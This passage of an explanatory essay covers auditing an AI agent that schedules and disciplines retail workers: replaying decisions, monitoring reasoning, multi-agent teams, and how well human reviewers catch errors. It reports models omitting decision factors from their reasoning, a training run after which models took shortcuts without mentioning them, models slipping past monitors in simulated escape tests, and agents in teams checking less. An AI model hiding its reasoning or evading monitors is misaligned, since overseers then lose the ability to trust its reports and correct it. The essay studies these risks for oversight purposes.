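If the auditor asks the agent in December why it moved Carla's shift in November, the model generates a plausible explanation from the records. It has no access to the original calculation beyond what the software stored. Asking the agent is therefore less reliable than replaying the case, though it would be quicker.

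The reasoning a model writes while it works is better evidence, but it can omit factors that affected the decision, as it did in the hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks. This problem may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to.

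Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run that was meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A vendor that trained an employment agent to avoid suspicious-sounding explanations could get a similar result. The log would contain fewer remarks about a worker's religion, but the agent would still give the same people the worst shifts.

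Auditors shouldn't ignore the reasoning, though. The institute also found that when it told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they got past a monitor more often when it could see only their actions. It concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the institute's earlier report, describes investigating incidents as one of the main purposes of oversight, and investigators will want every kind of evidence they can get.

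The auditor can treat a stated reason as a prediction and test it. Suppose the agent wrote that it moved Carla's shift because she had the most attendance points. The auditor replays Monday 50 times with her points reduced to two. If the agent still moves her shift about as often as before, her points made little difference.

An agent's general claims about its independence need the same caution. In April, somebody on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that would separate Luna's decisions from human ones. The reply, published under Luna's name in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, instead listed several kinds of decision, including changes to employees' schedules, and stated that "No human approved those decisions first." That may well be true, but it doesn't replace the logs.

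### When several agents share the work

The retailer could split its agent's job among three agents, one each for the rota, messages and attendance. Carla's case could then go wrong even if each agent followed its instructions. The rota agent moves the shift and leaves the messaging agent to tell her. The messaging agent tries once, fails, and records the failure where no other agent reads it. The attendance agent relies on the rota and marks her absent.

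Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using software and consulting tasks. Teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team.

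None of those tasks involved scheduling or disciplining staff, so the retailer would have to test the remedy itself. The retailer could make the attendance agent responsible for confirming that a worker knew about a changed shift before adding a point. The auditor could then replay Carla's week under the new instruction and count how many of the 50 runs still end in her dismissal. If the number barely falls, the log should show whether the agent skipped the check or did the check and added the point anyway.

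## Checking whether human review works

The manager who approved Carla's dismissal could have recounted her ten attendance points without noticing that two were wrongly given. An auditor therefore needs to know what reviewers look at, as well as whether somebody approved each decision.

### What the last reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in office work. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

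They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 such requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 33% | 39 seconds |
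| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its causes | 24% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The gain from linking the facts could be due to chance, because the adjusted difference was 8 percentage points, with an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as Carla's dismissal did, reviewers with either of the last two screens approved 7 of 30 bad requests.

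Real approval screens often resemble the first row. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. The retailer's dismissal screen should at least show the reason for each point, any recent change to the shift, whether the worker received the message, and any leave request for that date.

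### Every action, a sample or a whole record

The time a review takes depends on how much the reviewer checks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm read the record of an agent's web research and judged whether its answer was right. They took just under four minutes on average, with a loose limit of five. In the user study for *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people needed 90 to 145 seconds to answer one question about an agent's record, depending on the software they used.

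The estimates below assume 40 seconds for a glance, four minutes for a check against the log, and ten minutes if the reviewer also looks at outside evidence such as door passes. They assume two hours for a whole record, made up of 20 linked entries at four minutes each and a 40-minute talk with the worker. The retailer reviews a record when the worker reaches eight points. Under the earlier Poisson model, 5.1% of group A and 9.5% of group B reach eight points, or about 69 people a year.

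| Review design | Cases a year | Time per case | Hours a year | Wrongful points among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, at a glance | 50,000 | 40 seconds | 556 | 140 |
| Every action, against the log | 50,000 | 4 minutes | 3,333 | 140 |
| Random 1% of actions, with outside evidence | 500 | 10 minutes | 83 | 1 or 2 |
| Whole record at eight points | 69 | 2 hours | 138 | About 19 |

The figure of 19 was calculated by assuming that wrongful points are spread evenly among each group's points. Wrongful points make up 2.5% of group A's points and 4.3% of group B's. The 69 workers have 552 points in total.

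Checking every action against the log would take more than one and a half full-time jobs. A glance takes less time, but a wrongful point looks just like a valid one until the reviewer opens the leave file. The random sample shows how often the agent makes common errors, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Reviewing whole records misses about 120 wrongful points, but it finds the ones most likely to get someone fired while there is still time to remove them. The retailer could do both the random sample and the whole-record review in 221 hours a year.

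If the retailer set a limit only on points, the part-time worker who lost $4,000 through a hundred shift cuts would never get a review. The retailer also needs limits on lost hours and unpaid wages. If another 100 workers exceeded one of those limits, reviewing their cases would take an additional 200 hours.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that human reviewers should see only higher-impact or uncertain actions. For an employment agent, this works only if the employer measures the cumulative impact of the agent's actions rather than the impact of each action separately.

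### Reviewers who stop looking

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it can't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

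Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how people review permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

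An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making that checker the default. The testers also weren't risking their own work, but low stakes alone wouldn't explain why refusals fell as sessions went on.

If the retailer's reviewers also caught 13.6% of errors, they would find 19 of the 140 wrongful points by glancing at every action. Reading the 69 whole records would take a quarter of the time, and those records also contain 19 wrongful points, though the reviewers would still have to notice them. Anthropic's success with automated checking may not carry over either, because the request shows whether a command is dangerous but not whether an absence is protected. A simple program that searches for a leave request before the agent adds a point would probably help more.

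Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rely on automation lose, over time, the skills they need to check it. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their knowledge of the job. A manager who has never handled an absence, for example, may not know that family-leave law covers some unplanned absences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become a reflex long before any failure is visible, so an employer shouldn't wait for complaints before testing its review process.

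### When the advice is biased

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Washington, tested whether people correct an AI system's racial bias. The researchers analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online, who had four minutes per vacancy to pick three of five job candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to catch people who weren't paying attention. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias.

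Across 1,526 usable decisions, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI recommended only one group for well-paid jobs, they favoured that group about 90% of the time. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the AI's recommendations. The advice influenced even people who rated it as poor.

Participants who first took a test of unconscious racial associations chose about 13% more candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was significant, so this result only weakly supports bias training. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. The candidates were also so similar that following the advice may have seemed a harmless way to choose.

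Professionals followed AI advice less often but still let biased advice affect their choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, some from one that used both, and some got no advice. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

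The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They tended to favour women when working without AI, but favoured men when using the discriminatory system, which did the same. They also overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

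Neither experiment involved discipline. A shop manager usually knows the worker, which could help her notice a mistake or lead her to excuse a favourite.

A better display can also make reviewers too confident. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

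### What an auditor can measure

The override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or change, depends heavily on what they are reviewing. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of its plans. A low rate may mean the agent is usually right, and a high one may mean reviewers are following their own prejudices, as some of the European professionals did. An employer could also raise the rate by having the agent propose absurd warnings for managers to reject. The auditor should therefore check whether the overrides in a sample were correct, and compare the override rates for groups A and B.

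Time per case is most useful when it is very short. A reviewer who approves a dismissal in 15 seconds can't have read ten linked entries. A long time proves little, because she may have left the page open during lunch. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the time-ordered log took longer than those with the linked version and approved more bad requests.

The auditor can also count how often reviewers used evidence that the agent had not used, such as a leave file or a conversation with the worker. This mattered in a case that Uber drivers brought after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, notes that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had no examples or figures of those staff contacting a driver before deciding. Reviewers can fake this measure by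 opening a file without reading it or pasting the same sentence into every case, so the auditor should check how often the extra evidence changed the result.

Reversal rates on appeal are easy to misread because they depend on who appeals. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that 95% of 154 surveyed Uber drivers in New York who had appealed were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which is partly funded by Uber and helps drivers appeal, said 90% of the cases it opened had ended in reinstatement. The survey came from another drivers' group, and drivers who were back at work had less reason to answer it. According to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, some of the Guild's cases involved late inspections or missing paperwork, which drivers can fix even if the deactivation was correct.

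An employer can keep its reversal rate low by making appeals difficult. Rechecking old decisions avoids this problem, because it includes people who never appealed. Michigan did this after its automated unemployment system accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that 93% of the fraud findings checked in the first review were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) later reviewed another 14,454 cases and overturned 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged people's wages over a quarter, which could make them appear to have worked in weeks when they hadn't.

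The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. At the retailer, the auditor could copy a real record, add a point for a protected absence and send it to a manager at another shop, who wouldn't recognise the worker. The software must discard the manager's decision before it affects anyone. Twenty planted records would take 40 hours to review, and if managers caught half, the margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way. Sixty records would reduce the margin to 13 points but take 120 hours.

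Managers who reject everything would catch every planted error, so the auditor also has to count how many valid points they reject. An employer can make the test too easy by planting obvious mistakes or telling managers when it will happen. The auditor should base the planted errors on real ones and keep the test dates secret.

If managers catch half the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, they have probably missed about 30 more real ones. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

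### Who answers for the decision

Critics say that requiring human review can make automated discipline look legitimate without changing it. SmarterArticles applies two ideas from 2019 to California's SB 947, which requires a person to corroborate some automated disciplinary decisions. Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" describes systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decision, so that rules on fully automated decisions no longer apply. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes how the nearest person takes the blame when such a system fails. For example, a manager given 40 seconds per case could lose her job over a wrongful dismissal, while whoever set her workload goes unnoticed.

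Supporters of human review argue that without it, nobody takes responsibility. In *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, union leader Lorena Gonzalez accuses employers of "taking no responsibility" for firings by unchecked technology. A named reviewer gives the worker someone to question and leaves a record that a court can examine.

The Uber case supports both sides. Uber used its reviewers as a defence, and the lower court accepted it. The appeal court looked at what the reviewers had done and found little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023). It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which gave the drivers stronger rights to an explanation. The review requirement helped the drivers only because a court could demand evidence of the reviews, and they had to appeal before one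 did.

Human review is therefore worth requiring if the employer must also show that it works. Without the requirement, workers would be subject to the same agent and have no manager to question about its decisions. The critics are right about reviews in which a manager only signs off, because the experiments give little reason to expect an unprepared manager to catch a biased or mistaken recommendation.

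The retailer can assign responsibility more fairly by recording who set the reviewers' workload and the points limit, as well as who approved each dismissal. Reviewers also need the power to cancel earlier points and should have no stake in the outcome. At Andon Market, the staff who reviewed the dismissal had prompted the agent to consider it.
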